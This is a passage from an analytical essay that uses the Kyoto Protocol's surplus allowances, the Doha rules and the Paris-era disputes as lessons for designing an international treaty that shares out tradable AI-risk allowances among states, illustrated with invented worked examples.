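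As in the first period, the surplus came from targets that were higher than actual emissions. Ukraine's new target was 76% of its 1990 emissions, but its emissions in 2008–2010 were only about 42% of the 1990 level. Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had no targets in the first period, chose similarly generous ones for the second.

### The restrictions added at Doha

African countries, small island states and Brazil proposed strict limits on the surplus in 2011 and 2012, and by August 2012 they had a joint proposal on behalf of the developing countries. The EU could not agree on a position for three years because Poland opposed any change to the rules on saving allowances. It settled on a compromise in the second week of the UN climate conference in Doha in December 2012, and the conference adopted something very similar.

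Under the rules in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), countries could still save all their unused allowances, but these went into a separate account called the previous period surplus reserve. A country could use its reserve only at the end of the second period, and only to cover emissions above its new allocation. It could also buy from another country's reserve, up to 2% of its own first-period allocation.

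The Doha limits are close to the rule suggested earlier for a late developer's savings, which lets only the state that saved an allowance use it. In the worked example, C and D save 219 allowances over three years if no state can transfer any. Under the Doha limits, A could buy 0.3 of them in the next period and B could buy about 1. C could use the 48 it had saved whenever it outgrew its share.

Doha also restricted trade to countries with a target for the second period. Russia had told the secretariat in December 2010 that it would not take one, so it couldn't sell its surplus to countries that did. Point Carbon calculated that without Russia, countries could carry forward only 7.3 billion allowances. The decision left the status of Russia's allowances unclear. Most governments regarded a Kyoto allowance as a currency for meeting Kyoto targets, worthless to a country without one, but surplus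 holders could argue that it was property. The secretariat's final accounts for Russia list the number of allowances available to carry over as "NA" (not applicable).

Several governments went further and issued declarations about the surplus. Australia, Japan, Monaco and Norway said they would not buy allowances from the first period, and Liechtenstein and Switzerland said they would not use those of other countries. The EU made a weaker declaration, saying only that existing EU law did not allow surplus allowances to count towards its own climate targets for 2020.

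Kollmuss found a gap in the EU's position, because national surplus could support extra emissions by companies without any government buying or selling it. A national Kyoto allowance backed each EU carbon market permit for 2008–2012, Kyoto's first commitment period. Companies had about 2 billion spare permits at the end of 2012 and could save them all for later use, so the EU might need up to 2 billion surplus Kyoto allowances to back them.

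### Removing new surplus at source

The reserve dealt only with old allowances. To prevent a new surplus, the Doha amendment added Article 3.7ter, which cancels the positive part of

allocation for 2013–2020 − 8 × average yearly emissions in 2008–2010

Ukraine's target gave it about 5,650 million allowances for the eight years, and its recent emissions over the same length of time came to about 3,120 million, so the rule would cancel about 2,530 million. Kazakhstan would lose 695 million, Belarus 265 million and Australia 76 million, bringing the total to 3.6 billion. According to the same projections, these cancellations would turn the expected surplus into a shortage of 2.2 billion.

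Countries with second-period targets held about 5.7 billion old allowances, easily enough to fill that gap, but a country could use its savings only if its emissions exceeded its original allocation. Kollmuss gives the example of a hypothetical country that receives 9,600 allowances and loses 1,600 of them to Article 3.7ter. If it then emits 9,000 tonnes, it has to buy 1,000 allowances from abroad instead of using its savings, because its emissions are still below 9,600. If it had accepted a target of 8,000 in the first place, it could have covered the extra 1,000 from its savings. The rules thus gave Ukraine a reason to adopt a tougher target, which would let it use its 2.6 billion saved allowances.

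The choice of reference years was sensible. By December 2012 countries could no longer change their 2008–2010 emissions, so the rule gave them no reason to pollute more to protect their allocation, whereas the airport rule does give airlines a reason to fly. Countries would have had a reason to pollute more if they had expected a similar cut in every later period.

The EU avoided cancelling allowances under Article 3.7ter by applying the rule to its members as a group. Some members' surpluses offset others' shortages, and the EU's joint target was already below its recent emissions, so it had nothing to cancel. The rule would have cancelled more than 2.7 billion allowances if it had been applied to each country separately.

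An AI treaty would be vulnerable to the same arrangement. If A and C formed a bloc, they would share 23 allowances a year. Together they want 32 in year 1, so the bloc as a whole has no unused allowances to cancel, and A can use C's 16 spare allowances even if the treaty forbids transfers between blocs.

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus objected to Article 3.7ter so strongly that it seemed they might not ratify the amendment. In a note attached to its target, Ukraine called its surplus "legitimately acquired sovereign property". UNFCCC's *Request from Kazakhstan for clarification of the text of Article 3* (2013) describes a January 2013 letter in which Kazakhstan asked the secretariat to confirm how the new article should be read.

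The limits on using the old surplus took effect immediately because they were decisions of the conference. Article 3.7ter was an amendment to the treaty, so it could not take effect until enough countries had ratified it. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it applied to.

### Five governments cancel their surplus

The first period's accounts stayed open for years while countries checked their figures and traded to cover any shortfall. They closed on 18 November 2015, according to UNFCCC (2015). About two weeks later, at the Paris climate conference, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that they would cancel about 635 million surplus allowances.

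This was the largest voluntary retirement described here, more than 800 times the number of permits that holders in the EU carbon market have cancelled under Article 12(4). It shows that some governments will give up allowances they could legally keep. But it came to only about 5% of the estimated surplus, and the three largest holders, Russia, Ukraine and Poland, did not take part.

The cancellations probably prevented few emissions. EU law already barred the five governments from using the surplus towards their 2020 climate targets, hardly anyone wanted to buy it, and nearly three of the second period's eight years had already passed. Their main benefit was that they stopped later governments from claiming the allowances under a new agreement.

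### Australia's claim under the Paris Agreement

Australia's Kyoto targets were loose, at 108% of base-year emissions in the first period and 99.5% in the second. Australia also benefited from Article 3.7, which let a country count land-use emissions in its base year if land use had been a net source of emissions in 1990. Morel and Shishlov calculate that this increased Australia's allocation by 31.6% of its base-year emissions. Land clearing then declined, leaving Australia with surplus allowances.

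Under the Paris Agreement, which replaced Kyoto's allocated allowances with targets that each country chooses for itself, Australia promised to cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2030. Its government planned to count its Kyoto surplus towards this target. Official projections in December 2019 put the surplus at 411 million tonnes, enough to cover the 395 million tonnes of cuts still needed over the decade to reach 26%.

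Other countries objected. At the climate conference in Madrid that month, about 30 governments endorsed the San José Principles, which rule out using Kyoto allowances and other units from before 2020 towards Paris targets. A year later, Prime Minister Scott Morrison announced that Australia would not need the surplus, after new projections showed that it could reach the target without it.

Under its 2019 emissions projections, Australia would have needed 395 million tonnes of real cuts to meet its target without the surplus. It gave up the surplus when newer projections had made that requirement much smaller, though international pressure may also have contributed.

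### What Glasgow allowed to carry over

Governments settled the rules for the Paris carbon markets at the 2021 Glasgow conference, including the cancellation of 2% of new credits when they are issued. They let countries use some old credits from the Clean Development Mechanism, Kyoto's scheme for projects in developing countries. The credits had to come from projects registered in 2013 or later, and countries could count them only towards their first Paris targets. When a host country sold these credits, it didn't have to add the tonnes back to its own emissions, so both countries could benefit from the same saving. Analysts expected roughly 300 million credits to qualify.

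The Glasgow rules contained no equivalent route for surplus national allowances, and no third Kyoto period followed in which countries could use them. Countries had argued since the late 2000s about whether to sell, save or cancel the surplus, but most of it in effect lapsed.

### How much damage the surplus did

The surplus seems to have had little effect during the first period. Shishlov and colleagues calculate that the 36 countries together emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed. The surplus from the former Soviet bloc made up 2.2 billion of that, so the group would have met its combined target even without it. Special accounting rules for forests and other land use contributed another 0.4 billion. Without both, the group would have missed its target by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year, but countries could have covered 0.3 billion with credits from the Clean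 Development Mechanism.

The combined limit was slack, so removing the surplus would have changed emissions only slightly. Morel and Shishlov find that removing it would have mattered far more if the United States and Canada had taken part. The group would then have been short of allowances by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year, or 6.4% of its base-year emissions. A much tighter limit was therefore possible in principle, and the surplus is one reason the actual limit was looser.

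These calculations hold emissions fixed, so they can't show how governments would have behaved had they known there would be no surplus. A government that expects it can buy cheap allowances has less reason to build wind farms. Shishlov and colleagues did not measure the effect of domestic climate policies.

The larger potential harm was to the second commitment period and the Paris Agreement, but it mostly didn't happen, because governments later added restrictions and demand stayed low.

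### Was it the price of participation?

The surplus can be defended on the grounds that the treaty might not have taken effect without it. Kyoto could enter into force only when at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out, the treaty could not meet the emissions threshold without Russia. A target based on 1990 emissions required no cuts from Russia and gave it spare allowances to sell. Russia's ratification brought the treaty into force in 2005.

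Morel and Shishlov accept part of this argument. They conclude that rules tailored to particular countries helped to secure participation, and that such rules can be worthwhile in later agreements if they don't endanger the overall result. They also regard the common methods the treaty established for measuring and reporting emissions as essential to trust between countries.

This is a better argument for giving Russia a generous target for 2008–2012 than for letting it save the allowances it didn't use. Russia declined a second target two years before Doha restricted the surplus, so the right to save without limit had not been enough to keep it in. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus support the defence better, since they threatened to leave over Article 3.7ter itself. But their departure would have done little harm to the climate, because their proposed targets were so far above their recent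 emissions that meeting them would have required no new policies.

### What would recur with AI risk shares

Like Russia and Ukraine, States C and D would acquire their surplus without effort, but theirs would be proportionally much larger. Russia left a third of its allowances unused, while C and D would leave 73 of their 78 unused every year. Kyoto's surplus came from one economic collapse, and negotiators could shrink it by moving the reference years. A surplus that comes from allocating risk allowances by population recurs every year for as long as few countries build frontier AI.

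Applying Article 3.7ter to AI would therefore change the treaty fundamentally. If each state's next share were capped at its recent use under the lapse rule, A would keep 5 allowances, B 17, C 2 and D 3. The total limit would fall from 100 to 27, making the world safer than under the original treaty. But allowances would no longer be shared equally per person, because A would hold nine times as many per head as C. C might well object to losing 16 allowances in the same terms Ukraine used.

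Kyoto also supports the earlier warning that other states might not honour C's savings. The 1997 treaty let countries save unused allowances without limit, but governments restricted this in 2012, and there was no later period in which countries could spend what they had left after 2020.

Buyers would probably not refuse surplus allowances under an AI treaty. Norway and Switzerland could promise not to buy Russia's and Ukraine's surplus because they wanted lower emissions and needed few extra allowances. The buyers of AI risk allowances would be A and B, whose developers want to take far more risk than their shares permit. If both declared that they would not buy, this would work as well as the lapse rule, but each would lose a great deal by making the declaration and would gain by breaking it while the other kept to it.

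Penalties for exceeding AI risk allowances might be as weak as they were under Kyoto. Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* reports that, in serious cases, the missing allowances plus 30% were to be deducted from the country's allocation for the next period. A state that exceeded its share by 10 would therefore lose 13 later. This deters only states that intend to stay in the treaty, and Canada had already shown that a country facing a shortfall can leave.

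The departure of the biggest buyer would do much more harm in an AI treaty. Suppose A withdraws before year 3 and takes its 5 allowances with it. B, C and D have 95 allowances and want only 85, so the limit no longer binds and the price falls to zero. C and D then have no paying buyers for their allowances, much as happened to Russia and Ukraine without the Americans. A takes the 120 allowances' worth of risk it always wanted, which brings the world's total to 205, the same as with no treaty.

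## How the rule for unused shares changes the limit states agree to

The comparisons so far keep the limit at 100 allowances a year under every rule for unused shares. Negotiators who knew the rule in advance would probably choose a different limit.

In year 3 of the worked example, A and B want far more than they hold. If unused shares lapse, A uses 5% of the limit, B uses 17%, and C and D use 5 allowances between them. For a limit of L, the world therefore uses

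5 + 0.22 × L

When states can transfer allowances freely, they use the whole limit between them (leaving saving aside). Negotiators who would accept 50 allowances' worth of risk that year could set a limit of about 205 if unused allowances lapse, but only 50 if states can sell them.

The looser limit works only while C and D lack AI. If C built an industry, it could use its whole share and raise the total from 50 to about 85. If a later conference allowed transfers, the limit would have no effect, because the four together want 205.

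A limit of 100 with lapse and a limit of 27 with sales lead to the same risk, a total of 27, but they also differ in who pays. Under the second, A and B hold about 6 allowances and have to buy 16 from C and D, which would cost them about $143 billion in year 3 on the invented demand curve used earlier. C and D should therefore prefer a tight limit with sales, and A and B a loose one with lapse.

### When states choose their own allowances

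Economists have studied a harder case, in which no treaty sets the total and each state decides how many allowances to issue to itself. *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices* (Helm 2003) compares what such states do with and without trade. States that worry more about the pollution usually issue fewer allowances once they can trade, and states that worry less usually issue more, so trade can raise or lower the total.

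Holtsmark and Sommervoll (2008), in *International emissions trading in a non-cooperative equilibrium*, worked out a simple version with exact formulas. Translated into AI risk, state i avoids harm worth bᵢ whenever anyone gives up one allowance's worth of risk. Its own first cut costs nothing, and each further cut costs cᵢ more than the last. Without trade, each state cuts until the next cut would cost it as much as the harm it avoids, which happens after bᵢ/cᵢ cuts. With trade, the price settles at the average of the b's, written b̄, and the total number of allowances changes by

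the sum over all states of (bᵢ − b̄) / cᵢ

In this example, two states, E and F, would each use 40 allowances if they made no cuts. Each allowance used anywhere does $6 billion of harm to E and $2 billion to F. In the first case below, each further cut costs E $0.5 billion more than the last and F $1 billion more. In the second case, the increases are $2 billion for E and $0.5 billion for F.

| | E issues | F issues | Total used | Best total for the two together |
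|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, no trade | 28 | 38 | 66 | 56 |
| Case 1, trade | 26 | 42 | 68 | 56 |
| Case 2, no trade | 37 | 36 | 73 | 60 |
| Case 2, trade | 33 | 37 | 70 | 60 |

With trade, an allowance sells for $4 billion. F bears only $2 billion of the harm from each extra allowance, so it issues more. It stops when issuing another would lower the price of everything it sells enough to cancel the gain. E issues fewer, because each allowance it withholds spares it $6 billion of harm and costs $4 billion to replace. In case 1, F issues 42 allowances although it would never have used more than 40, so it deliberately creates hot air.

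Holtsmark and Sommervoll expect case 1 to be the usual one for climate, with small countries inflating their allowances, because a large country suffers more of the total harm and also has more cheap ways to cut emissions. In case 1, E loses $16 billion from trade and F gains $14 billion. In case 2 both gain, E by $3 billion and F by $14 billion. Helm had argued that every country might accept trade even if it raised emissions. Holtsmark and Sommervoll prove that this can't happen in their version with two countries, because the country that suffers more harm always loses when trade raises emissions. Helm also warned that countries may fail to agree on trade if it needs everyone's approval.

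In both cases, trade changes the total much less than cooperation would. D'Amato and Valentini (2011), in *A Note on International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices*, prove for Helm's model that a central authority would always set a tighter total than states choosing separately. They also show that some states might reject the central limit, and that in some cases no redistribution of permits would persuade them to accept it. *International emissions trading with endogenous taxes* (2010) concludes that, without such an authority, trade mostly redistributes income and leaves emissions at their old, inefficient level.

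AI probably doesn't fit case 1 neatly, because the most populous states aren't the ones with the most AI. Suppose A and C chose their own allowances in year 3, a first allowance was worth $10 billion to either, and each allowance used did $10 billion of harm, spread evenly over the world's population. Under the formula, C would then buy about 8 allowances from A, use fewer than 2 and retire the other 6. Trade would lower the total from about 116 to 108. But a small country with little AI bears hardly any of the harm and would gain by issuing allowances to sell. We can only guess which effect would be larger.

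### What the simulations found

Carbone, Helm and Rutherford (2008), in *The Case for International Emission Trade*, put Helm's idea into a model of the world economy in 2015. Five regions each chose how many permits to issue, and the rest of the world had no climate policy. Without trade, global emissions fell 7.8% below the level expected with no climate policy. They would have fallen 21.4% if the five regions had taken full account of the harm their emissions caused one another.

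The best trading group that no member wanted to leave was western Europe, China and the former Soviet Union, which achieved 14.0%. Western Europe issued permits for 27.8% of its expected emissions and bought the rest of what it needed. The former Soviet Union issued permits for 120.8%, so it had surplus permits, or "hot air", to sell even though no treaty had given it any.

China issued only 77.3%, although the model assumed that it put no value on protecting the climate. As the biggest seller, it earned more by keeping permits scarce. A market with one or two big sellers therefore did better than one with many. This matters for an AI treaty in which states choose their own shares, because D is really well over a hundred governments, and few of them could raise the price by holding back shares.

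Of the 26 possible trading groups, at least three ended up with higher emissions than without trade. The worst was the United States with the former Soviet Union, at 7.4%. These simulated results depend on what the researchers assumed each region would pay to avoid a tonne of carbon. When they raised the figures for China and the former Soviet Union, the three-member group cut emissions by 14.7%, but the regions would have cut 12.8% without trading. Carbone and colleagues caution against reading the numbers as precise estimates.

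### Equal shares change who wants a looser limit

Under a per-capita treaty, C can't give itself extra allowances. It gets more only if the whole limit rises, and then it receives 18% of the increase and bears 18% of the harm. That removes the incentive Helm described, but the limit still affects the price of allowances, so sellers want them to be scarce and buyers want them to be plentiful.

The table shows what each state would gain or lose in year 3, in billions of dollars, if the limit rose from 100 to 101. The figures use the earlier assumptions about demand and assume $10 billion of harm for each allowance used.

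| What happens to unused shares | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They lapse | +0.4 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Their owners sell them | +2.4 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −5.7 |

Whether unused allowances lapse or can be sold, A and B want a looser limit and C and D want a tighter one. The limit matters more to A, C and D when sales are allowed, because each extra allowance lowers the price of all the others and is used in full. When unused allowances lapse, only 22% of any increase gets used. The limit would fall if votes were weighted by population, because C and D would win, and rise if the AI powers decided.

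### Joining and holding out

A bigger obstacle is that A might not sign at all. The next table compares each state's position in year 3, in billions of dollars, with its position if there were no treaty and states used 205 allowances in total.

| What happens to unused shares | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They lapse | −462 | +55 | +320 | +1,068 |
| Their owners sell them | −386 | −42 | +273 | +929 |
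| The regime gives them to A and B by need | −139 | +92 | +189 | +630 |

A loses from the treaty under every rule, and it loses most if unused shares lapse, which is the safest rule. It would probably demand free reallocation or a higher limit in return for joining, much as Russia's generous target helped to secure its ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone, each allowance does $80 billion of harm, and A gains about $160 billion from a treaty even if unused shares lapse. How tight a limit A would accept therefore depends less on the rule than on how bad its government thinks a catastrophe would be.

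A small country in D gets the extra safety whether or not it joins, so under the lapse rule it gains nothing by joining. If only members can sell allowances, the income gives it a reason to join. Existing members might not want to admit it, though. In the simulation by Carbone and colleagues, the former Soviet Union would have liked to join a group of the United States and China, but its permits would have driven the United States out, and the model let the two members exclude it.

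### Saved allowances as a threat

Banking gives a state something to bargain with. In *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, Beccherle and Tirole (2010) studied countries that expect to negotiate a binding deal later. These countries pollute too much in the meantime, both because they free-ride and because they want to enter the talks in a strong position. Beccherle and Tirole apply this reasoning to permits that countries issue in advance or let holders save, and conclude that emissions stay high even after the deal.

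Suppose C has saved 48 allowances during three years without transfers, and the treaty then opens a market in a year when demand is the same as in year 3. D keeps its own savings off the market. If C sells all 48 at once, the price per allowance falls from $5.25 billion to $2.85 billion. C earns $137 billion from them, but loses $38 billion on the allowances it would have sold anyway and suffers $86 billion of extra harm. It still gains about $12 billion, so a threat to sell them all is believable, although C would gain more by selling only about 27. D would lose around $425 billion if C sold all 48, and might pay C a great deal not to sell.

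The threat has no force against A, the state that takes the most risk, because A would welcome the sale. If C can't transfer its savings and wants only 2 allowances a year, it also has nothing to threaten with until it builds an AI industry or rents space to foreign developers. A ban on selling saved allowances would therefore weaken the threat and keep the allowances away from A.

Applying Beccherle and Tirole's result to AI is conjecture, because it comes from a theoretical model of climate talks and no state has yet tried to bargain with saved risk allowances.

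### The dispute over Plan A's national caps

The national caps on robots and computing hardware in the AI Futures Project's Plan A give the clearest view of how an argument over limits might go. For robots, the United States would object to caps based on existing numbers, while equal caps per person would reduce China's lead. (China has about four times as many people, so this holds only if it would otherwise have more than four times as many robots.)

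The two countries' positions would probably reverse for computing power. The United States has most of it, so equal shares per person would suit China, and shares based on existing stocks would suit the United States. Each side could concede one formula in exchange for the other, though neither government has proposed this.

The rule for unused caps affects how hard states would fight over the formula that sets each country's cap. If a country could buy another's unused cap, a formula that gave it too little would cost it money, whereas if unused caps lapsed, it would have to build fewer robots. Plan A's permits trade only within national caps, so the formula would decide how much each country can build.

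*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, makes the more basic objection that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to allow. The plan does explain in detail how countries would monitor each other's computers, and how the United States and China could destroy each other's computers if the deal collapsed. But when a Chinese company in the scenario finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, the two presidents settle the matter by threatening and bargaining. The scenario expects bans on practices that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think unsafe. The critique argues that an agreement ought to leave less room for this kind of bargaining, and that neither the United States nor China would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

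One of the plan's authors replied that even a deal without much structure would be better than none, and invited better proposals. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments would hesitate to sign. A population formula would supply only half of the missing structure, because it divides the limit without determining who sets it. By the figures above, a limit set by bargaining power would be looser than one set by population.

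The critique also doubts that China would want the deal, since its models are perhaps only eight months behind and it leads in many other technologies. The author replied that the country falling behind has more reason to sign. If so, a state's view of a given cap could reverse within a few years, and it might then reject a formula it had accepted.

### When the limit is later relaxed

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at how a treaty limiting the computing power used to train a model would end. States would relax the treaty by raising the limit in steps. He surveyed about eight agreements, mostly on arms and the environment, and none sets conditions under which the whole treaty lapses because it has achieved its purpose.

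The proposed treaty would last five years, while a new organisation works out when development is safe enough to continue. If states couldn't agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

Finke doesn't discuss saved allowances, but his timetable would be bad for anyone holding them. If states doubled the limit from 100 to 200 in a year with year 3's demand, the price of an allowance would fall from $5.25 billion to $0.25 billion. Forty-eight saved allowances that had been worth $252 billion on paper would then be worth at most $12 billion, and nothing if the treaty ended.

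Holders would see this coming. If there is a chance x that the treaty ends before next year, and saved allowances then become worthless, saving pays only if

(1 − x) × next year's price > (1 + r) × this year's price

With a 5% interest rate and a 30% chance that the treaty ends, next year's price would have to be more than 1.5 times this year's to make holding an allowance worthwhile. Most holders would sell or use their allowances before the end of the fifth year, so the treaty's last months could be the most dangerous. Finke similarly warns that developers who were confident the treaty would end would use the time beforehand to prepare.

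A later increase in the limit can also cancel out C's retirements, and the retirements might help cause that increase. One condition Finke considers for relaxing a treaty is the absence of harmful AI incidents. If C's retirements keep risk down, incidents become less likely, which strengthens the case for raising the limit. Finke calls a record without incidents weak evidence, because a calm period under restrictions reveals little about what would happen without them. C could ask for the conditions to depend on progress in safety research instead, which its retirements would not affect.

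A limit on risk would need relaxing less often than a limit on compute. Safer training runs need fewer risk allowances, so developers could do more of them under the same limit. Saved and retired allowances would then keep their value for longer. Finke thinks restrictions that capture the danger directly could work without relaxation conditions, but he calls designing such restrictions an unsolved problem.
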